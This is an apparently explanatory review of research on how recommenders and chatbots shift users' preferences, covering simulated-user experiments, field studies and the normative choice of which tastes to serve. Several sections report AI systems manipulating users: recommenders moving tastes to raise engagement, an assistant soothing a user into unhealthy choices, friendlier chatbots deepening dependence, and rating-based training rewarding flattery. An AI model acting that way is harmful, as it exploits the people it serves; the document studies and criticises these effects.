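To forecast how a new recommender would shift a user's preferences, the designer starts with the user's history and lets the new recommender pick a menu. The trained model simulates the user's choice from that menu. The designer then adds the menu and the choice to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many such runs gives the expected preferences at each future step.

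Old recommenders may already have changed what users like, so Carroll and colleagues also built a version that starts from users' initial preferences. One network estimates these preferences from a user's later behaviour, and another simulates what would have happened under a different recommender.

The designer has to supply the choice model because choices alone don't show how much of the user's behaviour is noise. If a listener picks jazz over folk 73% of the time, the logit formula gives that rate for a utility gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1, and also for a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2. The Baum-Welch algorithm can learn the choice rule and the dynamics together, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it requires the dimension of the hidden state as an input and assumes linear dynamics. The simpler of the methods for recovering tastes from ratings also assumes linear dynamics.

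Even the right choice model may leave preferences undetermined. If the network predicts a 50% chance of jazz from a mixed menu, the listener could be indifferent between jazz and folk, or equally likely to be a jazz fan or a folk fan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general, but say it caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted the network's output to a blend of four bell-shaped curves.

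### Simulated users who adopt convenient tastes

To check the estimates against true preferences, Carroll and colleagues had to simulate the users. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it runs from −1 to 1. Users choose by a version of the logit formula that also favours item types that fill more of the menu.

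The rule for how tastes change comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suggested that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview works out what they would do if they held it, and judges the result partly by the new worldview and partly by the current one:

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{value by the new worldview} + \lambda \times \text{value by the current one}$$

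Suppose a jazz fan expects menus with one mediocre jazz record, worth 0.3 to them, and one excellent folk record. The folk record would be worth 1 if they became a folk fan, but is worth 0.2 by their current taste. With *λ* = 0.9, switching to folk is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is less than 0.3, so they stay with jazz. With *λ* = 0.8, switching is worth 0.36, so they switch.

Bernheim and colleagues proved in their online appendix that people with a high enough *λ* never leave a worldview if they would value their present behaviour less under every other worldview.

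Carroll and colleagues set *λ* to 0.9 and made the choice of new tastes noisy. (Their published formula draws the expected item from the menu alone. Taken literally, this would make the current taste irrelevant, because the item wouldn't depend on which taste the user adopts.)

In their model, users also expect the next menu to exaggerate the latest one. Users cube each item type's share of the latest menu, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. After a menu with 60% jazz and 40% folk, they expect 77% jazz and 23% folk. A recommender that shows slightly more jazz can therefore make a taste for jazz look considerably more convenient.

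Finally, they gave the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes. Users start with tastes around 130° on the circle. Users whose tastes reach 270° choose carefully, while those at 80° choose more randomly. On a menu with equal amounts of everything, the logit formula gives an average value per choice of about 0.86 at 270° and 0.45 at 80°. A recommender can therefore get more value over many steps by moving users to 270°, even though 80° is much closer to where they started.

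### How well the forecasts worked

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of the log's 10,000 simulated histories, each 10 steps long, and tested it on the other 2,500. The network predicted users' next preferences in the test histories almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true dynamics.

They also tested a choice model that assumed the wrong amount of noise for some tastes. The estimates were still nearly as good, though larger errors in the noise made them worse. The wrong model also predicted choices less accurately, so in practice a designer could notice the drop in accuracy and use it to improve the model.

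Forecasting preferences under a new recommender is harder because the recommender may produce histories unlike any in the log. Carroll and colleagues tested such a forecast by predicting simulated users' average tastes under a recommender that always shows equal amounts of everything. The predictions resembled the users' actual tastes.

This test was easier than it might seem because in half of the logged histories, the recommender already showed an even menu 80% of the time. If each menu was drawn independently, about 11% of that half (0.8^10) would contain only even menus, or about 400 of the 7,500 histories used for training.

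The log contains much less evidence about recommenders that repeatedly push one type of item. In the other half of the histories, each menu was drawn at random from what appear to be 72 possible menus, each concentrated around one direction. There is only about an 8% chance that a given one of these menus appears three times in a row anywhere in the training data. To predict the effect of repeated pushes, the network must therefore extrapolate from similar sequences.

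### Natural shifts and penalties

Engagement, measured here as the value of the chosen items, doesn't show whether a recommender has changed users' tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues use the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with random menus as reference points they consider relatively safe, rather than trying to define which changes are good. They call the changes that would occur with random menus natural preference shifts, although random menus are a debatable standard for what is natural.

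They score each chosen item three times, by the user's current tastes, by the initial tastes *u*₀ and by the natural tastes *u*ⁿ. The penalised objective is a weighted sum of the three:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{n}\right]$$

In the experiments both weights were 1, which is equivalent, up to scale, to using engagement minus a third of the gap between it and each of the other scores. An item at 270° scores 1 for a user whose tastes have moved there but −0.77 for someone with tastes at 130°, so the recommender gains much less from moving a user's tastes.

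The researchers trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Short-sighted recommenders maximised only the reward from the next choice, while long-horizon recommenders maximised the total reward over time. The table shows average totals per user, with small differences due to rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement (current tastes) | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
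|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 for the short-sighted one, but the lowest sum, 6.33 against 9.69. It had moved users towards 270°. The penalty raised its sum to 16.05 and cut its engagement to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop in engagement slight, but it is about 30%. The rise in the sum is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it.

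The last row is also odd because the items users chose suited their initial tastes (6.21) better than their tastes when choosing (5.28). The penalty measures only how well the chosen items fit the reference tastes, not how far tastes have changed. A recommender can therefore score well by continuing to serve a user's old tastes after those tastes have changed.

These recommenders trained on the true simulated users, which a real designer couldn't do. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training on users simulated by the learned model. They then compared the true sum for each recommender with the sum the learned model predicted:

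| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, unpenalised | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, unpenalised | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well with the learned model, giving a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. The predictions also ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but swapped the order of the two penalised ones.

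But the predictions were much too favourable to the unpenalised recommenders. The one trained on the learned model had a predicted score of 1.48 by natural tastes, but its true score was −1.83. Those recommenders probably produced the histories least like those in the log. A designer could use such a model to compare candidates, but shouldn't rely on it to judge whether a single recommender is safe.

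### What randomness in the log contributes

The log in these experiments was unusually informative because its menus were random, whereas an ordinary recommender's menus depend on what users have chosen. With an ordinary service's log, an analyst can compare users with the same history, but only if the service records everything its recommender uses and some of those users happened to see different menus.

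Many recommenders include some randomness. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) describe each random selection as a "micro experiment" on one user. To use such an experiment, the service has to log an item it could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was to be selected compared with the one shown.

Suppose a music service picks two records for each user and flips a coin to decide which one to show. For 2,000 users, one record is instrumental and the other is sung. In this group, 60% of users shown the instrumental record finish it, compared with 55% of those shown the sung one. For another 1,000 users, both records are instrumental, and 80% of these users finish the one they are shown. For a further 1,000, both records are sung, and 40% finish the one they are shown.

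Comparing everyone by what they heard gives 70% for instrumental records and 47.5% for sung ones. Most of that gap exists because the service picks instrumental records for people who finish more music. Within the mixed pairs, chance alone decided who heard what, so the 5-point difference there is the effect. Athey and colleagues proved that comparing within pairs works even if nobody has recorded the traits that led the service to pick each pair. If the two records weren't equally likely to be shown, the analyst gives more weight to users who got the less likely one.

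The result measures the effect of instrumental records as this service selects them, including the effect of anything that tends to go with them, such as a slower tempo. The method also provides little information about users who nearly always get the same kind of record. The unshown item must come from the same random process as the shown one, so a runner-up that the service would never have shown can't be used.

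Measuring preference shifts would require a later outcome, such as the genre a user picks next month. Even then, a difference could arise because the recommender responded to the first record by showing more like it. Showing a random menu at the end would help separate a change in taste from a change in the options shown.

Micro experiments measure the effect of one exposure, while a new recommender changes a sequence of them. If the old recommender had a 50% chance at each step of showing the menu that the new one would pick, one user in 1,024 would have received ten such menus in a row. For thirty menus, the share would be about one in a billion.

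*Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) examines when logs are enough to evaluate a new policy if the state is hidden. One family of methods considers the new policy's choices only on histories already in the log. Zhang and Jiang proved that no such method can efficiently evaluate every policy that, like a recommender, responds to a user's history. Fitting a model and simulating new histories can work, which supports the general approach of Carroll and colleagues.

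That result holds only if the log covers the hidden states well, the true model is among those considered, and the old policy gives every action a reasonable chance. Also, either the old policy must ignore history, as the random menus did, or each observation by itself must help distinguish all the hidden states. This second condition requires at least as many possible observations as states, which is unlikely if tastes vary finely and people only choose from short menus. When neither of these last two conditions holds, as in many ordinary logs, the problem is open, and Zhang and Jiang conjecture that it is intractable.

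A designer can prepare for future forecasts by deciding how to randomise menus now. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) frames this as choosing the probabilities that would give the most accurate estimate of a future policy's value while still giving current users good recommendations. Another option is to evaluate only policies close to the current one, because estimates for very different policies vary too much to be useful. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) belongs to a line of work that takes this approach.

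### Attempts with real users

The public dataset KuaiRand gives an idea of how much ordinary logs differ from random ones. It comes from a video app that occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of recommendation for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, which measures how much of a video people watched, was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random ones.

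Simple corrections only partly closed the gap. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each user's average from the ordinary data and then matched the overall level to the random data. This cut the average error for video categories by 80%, mostly by fixing the overall level. The error in how categories compared with each other fell by only 21%. Correcting each category separately, based on nine days of random data, gave an average error of 0.025 on the following eight days, compared with 0.053 for a single correction across all categories.

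The random videos appeared one at a time in an otherwise ordinary feed, so KuaiRand doesn't show how tastes would develop if every menu were random. That experiment would be hard to run, since people watched so little of the random videos that many would probably leave. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users couldn't leave and had to choose something from every menu.

Some researchers learn from real histories of changing behaviour. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) presents a model whose estimates of users' preferences moved in line with the categories those users interacted with. However, this checks the estimates only against behaviour. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) also notes that the 2023 paper focuses on changes with outside causes rather than those due to recommendations.

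A recommender trained on logs can also do well in live use without evidence that it changed users' tastes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a video service where a correction for showing several items at once raised watch time by 0.85%. The system's design assumed that recommendations affect users later, but the tests didn't separate that effect from the effect of showing different videos.

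Other researchers have returned to simulation because they can't observe true preferences. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) tests its method on simulated users who get bored, and *HorizonBench* (2026) generates conversations from known preferences that change after life events. Real conversations wouldn't be enough to determine how preferences changed, because the same conversation can fit several preference histories.

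*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, by Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues at Google (2024), is the closest attempt to forecast a new system's effects with real data. They simulated new users of YouTube Music, who choose artists they like when they sign up. They trained the simulation on logs from several earlier sign-up systems, to help it generalize to new ones, and ran it on the service's actual software. They report that it reliably predicted how new sign-up systems would perform on key measures in live use.

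Hsu and colleagues treat each person's tastes as fixed, and infer them from the artists the person played most in the first weeks after signing up. They acknowledge that early recommendations affect this listening, but expect the influence to shrink over a longer period as users search and explore. That is reasonable if tastes are fixed. If recommendations change tastes, they have more time to do so over a longer period, and the simulation would use the changed tastes as people's tastes at signup.

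## What experiments on live platforms and chatbots have measured

Carroll and colleagues could check their forecasts because they had programmed their simulated users' tastes. Researchers who study real people can randomise what those people see, but they have to infer tastes from choices, ratings or survey answers, all of which can change while tastes stay the same.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

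In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the app ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip, so it directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed.

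Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the boosted group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. During the campaign, compared with the control group, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Their total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and their night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

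Most of the boosted group never received a clip, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that a clip received because of the boost raised night use by 93%. But that percentage is relative to the average user, and the average includes the third or so of users who never opened the app at night that week. The increase was probably much smaller relative to what the recipients would otherwise have watched at night.

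Luo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need any change in taste. A recommender that seldom shows a type of video learns little about whether the user likes it. They also assume that updating the recommender is costly, so it ignores small revisions to its estimates. In their model, a user would be happiest if a share *θ* of the feed were of a certain type. The recommender estimates this share as *m*₀ and fills the feed accordingly. On average, the user's responses move the estimate a fraction *ω* of the way towards the truth:

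$$m_1 = m_0 + \omega\,(\theta - m_0)$$

The feed changes only if *m*₁ is far enough from *m*₀.

Suppose a listener would be happiest with 60% jazz, but the service estimates 20% and plays that much. Ordinary listening moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to 24%. If the service ignores changes of less than 10 percentage points, it keeps playing 20% jazz. A week-long jazz promotion provides much better evidence and moves the estimate halfway, to 40%. The service then plays 40% jazz after the promotion ends, and the listener uses it more, although their taste has not changed.

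### Did the recommender learn, or did the viewers change?

In the boosted group's feeds, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the recommender had revised its estimates.

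But the feeds would also have changed if the clips had given viewers a new taste for celebrities, because the recommender responds to what they watch. In almost every category, viewers also watched a slightly larger fraction of the videos they were shown. This could be because the recommender chose better videos or because viewers enjoyed the videos more. Luo and colleagues think viewers probably didn't become more attached to the app in general, because they spent no more time on its live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't include.

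The app's ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may see more gaming videos whatever the recommender has learned about them. If this were the whole explanation, the feeds should have moved back towards normal as the extra night use faded. The extra share of celebrity videos shrank from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the extra share of gaming videos didn't shrink.

The smaller category changes are less certain than they look, because the analysis counts each person's days as separate evidence. For total app use, counting each person once a week reduces the effect from about 13 standard errors to about 5. A test of the model's main prediction was inconclusive. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were highest for that group, but the differences between groups could easily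 be due to chance.

To find out why the effect lasted, the app could have deleted the campaign week's data for a random half of the boosted users before updating its recommendations. If their night use had returned to normal, the recommender's learning would have been responsible. If it had stayed high, the viewers themselves would have changed, though perhaps only by getting into the habit of staying up late.

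### How much a recommendation adds on Netflix

A person who watches a recommended film might have watched it anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* separates the two influences by giving each title a bonus when Netflix recommends it. The utility of title *j* to user *i* on day *t* is

$$U_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \beta_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{title } j \text{ recommended to user } i] + \text{noise}$$

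*B* is a list of numbers describing the title's features, and *A* is the user's current taste for each feature. The full model has separate bonuses for the large banner at the top of the page, the 25 most prominent titles, and the top 100. The researchers fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American users, who could choose from some 7,000 titles.

The model uses a neural network to weight the descriptions of the titles a person has watched and combine them into a current preference state. In a simplified version, someone who watched a comedy, described as (1, 0), and then a thriller, described as (0, 1), might have the state (0.3, 0.7) if the network puts more weight on recent viewing. The model doesn't store a separate taste for each user, so people with the same history get the same state.

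Such a state, like the curve that Sadhukhan and colleagues fitted to film ratings, can predict choices well without showing that watching the thriller changed the person's taste. The Netflix researchers write that they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating state dependence from lasting differences between people.

Separating the bonus from a recommendation from the user's taste requires some randomness in who sees the recommendation. Netflix varies some recommendations to gather data, so users with similar data sometimes see different titles. Comparing these users shows how much a recommendation adds, as in the micro experiments that Athey and colleagues describe. The main estimates rely on the assumption that, after the model accounts for all the information the recommender had, the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random.

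To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it made one category, such as unscripted shows, more prominent at the expense of other titles. The researchers measured where the lost viewing went. For example, if documentaries lose 100 viewings because fewer are shown, and comedies gain 30 of them, then 30% of the lost viewing moved to comedies. The model's predicted percentages had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. This is good evidence that the model can predict how a change in menus affects viewing, but the experiment didn't test whether viewing changes taste.

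According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it on a given day. The people who actually get the recommendation are far more likely still to watch. The researchers split the gap between these people and an average user who doesn't get the recommendation into three parts:

| Reason for the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| They were more likely to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
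| A recommendation raises anyone's chance of watching | 6.8% |
| The recommendation has a larger effect on them than on an average user | 41.9% |

The last figure depends heavily on the logit formula, because the model gives each title the same bonus for every user. A bonus that triples the odds raises one viewer's chance of watching from 1% to 2.9% and another's from 20% to 43%. The second viewer gains far more percentage points without being more responsive to recommendations in the ordinary sense.

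The bonus may also work partly by changing people's beliefs about whether they will enjoy a title. A recommendation can make people aware of a title and suggest that they will like it, and the researchers designed the bonus to cover both effects.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's political opinions as well as what they watch, as some critics fear. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans, using a site they built to look like YouTube.

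In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. About a week later, they watched a video on the topic and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four real YouTube recommendations. Two of the four videos took the same side as the one just watched on balanced menus, compared with three on slanted menus. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered the questions again right afterwards.

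Compared with balanced menus, slanted menus led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Someone who picked at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the different menus are enough to explain these results.

Opinions barely moved on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted menus moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. A change of 0.03 equals about one person in eight moving one step on every five-point question.

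The study also includes a small test of whether watching a video changes what people want to watch. Moderates started with a randomly assigned liberal or conservative video. When both groups then chose from balanced menus, a difference in their choices would suggest that the first video had changed their taste, but the researchers detected none. With slanted menus, the first video did affect later choices, but it had also determined what was on the menus. The test is weak because people could skip ahead after 30 seconds.

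In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or didn't. Whether the videos grew more extreme had no detectable effect on their opinions. Among moderates, opinions did differ between those shown a liberal sequence and those shown a conservative one, so the survey could detect persuasion.

These experiments don't measure effects over months or years. Suppose each session shifts opinions by 0.01, too little for them to detect. If the shifts add up, 30 sessions would move someone by 0.3, but if each one wears off before the next, the total never gets much above 0.01. Measuring a single session can't distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues also point out that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group, and that their recommendations didn't draw on people's viewing histories as YouTube's can.

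### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both over four weeks of conversations with a chatbot.

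The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They created the versions by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Replies from the friendlier versions included jokes, descriptions of feelings and claims of personal experiences. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

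The researchers measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. At the end they also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future. The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

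| Measure | Advantage of the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over, average | 6.0 points |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

Liking and wanting diverged on average. People found the friendlier versions slightly less engaging after each conversation and the colder ones slightly more engaging. Sadness at the end of the week rose for everyone, but faster with the friendlier versions. Calculated from the published coefficients, the gap in sadness between the friendly and cold versions grew by about 0.9 points a week.

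The evidence that liking fell is stronger than the evidence that wanting grew. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and they could be sad to say goodbye without craving more. Comparing emotional with political conversations shows a clearer divergence between liking and wanting. Emotional conversations were more engaging at first but lost that advantage over the month. Meanwhile, the gap between the two topics in how much people relied on the chatbot, for instance by acting on its advice, grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points.

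Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends and found that 23% of people liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. The study's totals imply that the figure would be about 28% if the two trends were unrelated, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The friendlier versions led about one more person in every 23 to like the chatbot less but miss it more.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. A month later, the chatbot's friendliness had made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. Repeated sessions therefore seem to matter, and an experiment as short as the half-hour comics test would probably have missed the effect.

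### What ratings and return visits would reward

A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for friendliness in how engaging people found the chatbot. The advantage would be 4 points in ratings from the twentieth conversation, and ratings of helpfulness would show no advantage.

People would probably also return more often to the friendlier versions, since they were sadder to leave them and more interested in AI companionship afterwards. This is a guess, because Kirk and colleagues paid people to attend. A system trained on voluntary return visits might keep getting friendlier while people enjoyed it less.

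The researchers did observe one unpaid choice. At the end of the study, people could leave at once or take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The rate was highest for a moderately friendly version but also high for the coldest one, so the friendlier and colder versions didn't differ significantly on average. People may have had different motives, though, which a developer who only counted goodbyes would miss. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

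After a month, the chatbot's friendliness had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. A developer could not have learned from ratings or goodbyes whether the chatbot was good for them.

People's beliefs had changed as well. On average, people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. But compared with those who talked to the colder versions, those who talked to the friendlier ones placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale, and rated AI systems 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. Some of their greater interest in AI companionship may come from these new beliefs.

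### Preferring a chatbot to a person

In newer studies, people report whether they would rather turn to an AI or a human for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for AI support rose by 11.6% and preference for human support fell by 10.3%. Among those with no set topic, preference for AI support rose by 9.5% and preference for human support fell by 5.4%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

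The paper's explanation is that people's beliefs change as they learn what a chatbot can do for them emotionally. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial with the same design, and probably the same trial, in which emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group but only 10% in the group with no set topic. If a taste for AI support grew steadily with each supportive conversation, the second group's preference for AI should have risen much less than the first group's, but it rose almost as much. Changed beliefs fit this result better, because a few good conversations may be enough to convince someone that a chatbot can help.

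People can also come to prefer AI because the alternative seems worse. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people had 12 conversations about personal problems with an AI over three weeks, while a control group had none. Every week, the researchers asked whether people preferred advice from an AI or from humans. If flattery from an AI makes talking to friends feel like more work, as described in the paper's title, people may choose the AI more often without liking it any better. Separate ratings of conversations with AI and with humans would help show which had changed.

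### Tastes, menus, beliefs and habits

None of the four main experiments isolates a change in taste:

| Study | What changed | What could explain it without new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Time spent on the app, especially at night | Different feeds, or a habit of staying up late |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Which titles people watched | More prominent titles, or beliefs about their quality |
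| Liu and colleagues | Which videos people chose, and in a few cases their opinions | Different menus for the choices, and new information for the opinions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, sadness at parting, and interest in AI companionship | New beliefs about AI, or a daily routine |

Kirk and colleagues come closest, because each person talked to the same version of the chatbot all month, so a change in the options shown can't explain why ratings of the friendlier and colder versions moved in opposite directions. But each person rated only their own version, and may have judged it against what they had come to expect from it.

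A follow-up could end the month by letting everyone try both a friendly and a cold version, then choose freely between them for several weeks without pay. If those who had spent the month with the friendly version still chose it more often, unfamiliarity with the cold version would be a less likely explanation. A few weeks without any chatbot before the free choice would also give a daily habit time to fade.

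## Which of a person's changing preferences should the system serve?

Better experiments might one day tell a designer exactly how a system changes its users' tastes, but the designer would still have to decide which of those tastes to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this choice. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

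The problem gets worse if training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up happy with her fast food, although the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

### Rewards that depend on who is judging

Engineers usually model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A reward function that never changes scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is the planning horizon.

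A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's state of mind, *θ*. This covers tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person would judge a step, so it combines what this reference calls the preference state and beliefs. The system's actions can change it, and every *θ* has its own reward function:

$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

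We can use any *θ* to evaluate any step, including steps where the person had a different *θ*. For example, people can say today how they would want a system to treat them after it had changed their minds.

If one policy is best according to every *θ* the person could reach, it is the natural choice. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if there is no such policy.

### Two versions of Bob

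In their main example, a service can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. Each version of Bob scores these actions differently:

| Action | Score by Bob's original tastes | Score by his altered tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob does not want to see this content, even if he became a believer, while the altered Bob always wants it. No policy is best for both, so it is normatively ambiguous which Bob's preferences the system should serve.

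If the service scores each step by Bob's tastes at the time, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Showing them throughout totals 100(*H* − 2) over *H* steps, while leaving Bob alone totals 10*H*. Showing the videos gives the lower total over two steps (0 against 20) but the higher total over three (100 against 30). The service therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist at any horizon above two steps. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have a similar objective, because they add up engagement as it happens.

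Someone could reply that if the scores are right, Bob gains more than he loses. This assumes that 100 points are worth the same to both Bobs. The original Bob could also insist on a much larger penalty to cover all the steps that follow. The altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and this could go on without end.

Adding up scores this way can even go against a preference that every version of a person shares. In another example, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the influenced version scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Yet over two steps, influencing the person once and then leaving them alone totals 0 + 25 = 25, while never influencing them totals 5 + 5 = 10, because the influenced version gives both options higher scores.

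Treating tastes as part of the world's state, so that a single reward function covers everything, doesn't avoid the problem, because that function must still use some *θ* to score each step. The obvious choice is the current *θ*, but that choice led the service to change Bob.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want nudges even when she is too tired to welcome them.

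Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, though some would find the nudge paternalistic. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't satisfy anyone who thinks they should be treated differently. More data about their tastes wouldn't help, because the rule doesn't include a judgement about which tastes deserve more weight.

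The description leaves out facts that seem relevant, such as whether the videos mislead Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that a designer could anticipate and measure every such fact in a system that influences users in many ways.

### Eight possible objectives

They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose tastes score each step:

| Objective | How it scores step *t* | What the designer has to learn |
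|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the tastes at that step, $R_{\theta_t}$ | How tastes will develop under the system |
| Final | By the tastes at the end, $R_{\theta_H}$ | Which tastes the user will end up with, and how they would judge earlier steps |
| Initial | By the tastes at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$ | Today's tastes, including how they would judge later situations |
| Natural-shift | By the tastes expected without the system, $\sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{inaction})\,R_\theta$ | Which tastes would have arisen without the system |
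| Constrained | As real-time, but only with policies that leave the development of tastes unchanged | How tastes develop with and without the system |
| Myopic | As real-time, but looking only one step ahead | Current tastes |
| Privileged | By one chosen set of tastes, $R_{\theta^*}$ | The chosen tastes, which the user may never actually have |
| ParetoUD | By every reachable set of tastes, none of which may prefer inaction | All the tastes the system could produce, and how each would judge every policy |

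The argument for the real-time objective is that the person living through a moment should judge it. The objective's weakness is that the system can score higher by changing that person's preferences, as it did with Bob.

The final objective relies on hindsight, since people's judgements often improve with experience. But it gives the system even more freedom, because earlier versions of the person have no say. With this objective the service would influence Bob even at a horizon of one step, since the altered Bob scores that step at 100 and the original Bob would have scored inaction at only 10. Training chatbots on human ratings can resemble this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. If flattery or an air of authority wins them over along the way, training rewards it. (Carroll and colleagues stress that such comparisons with existing methods depend on simplifying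 assumptions.)

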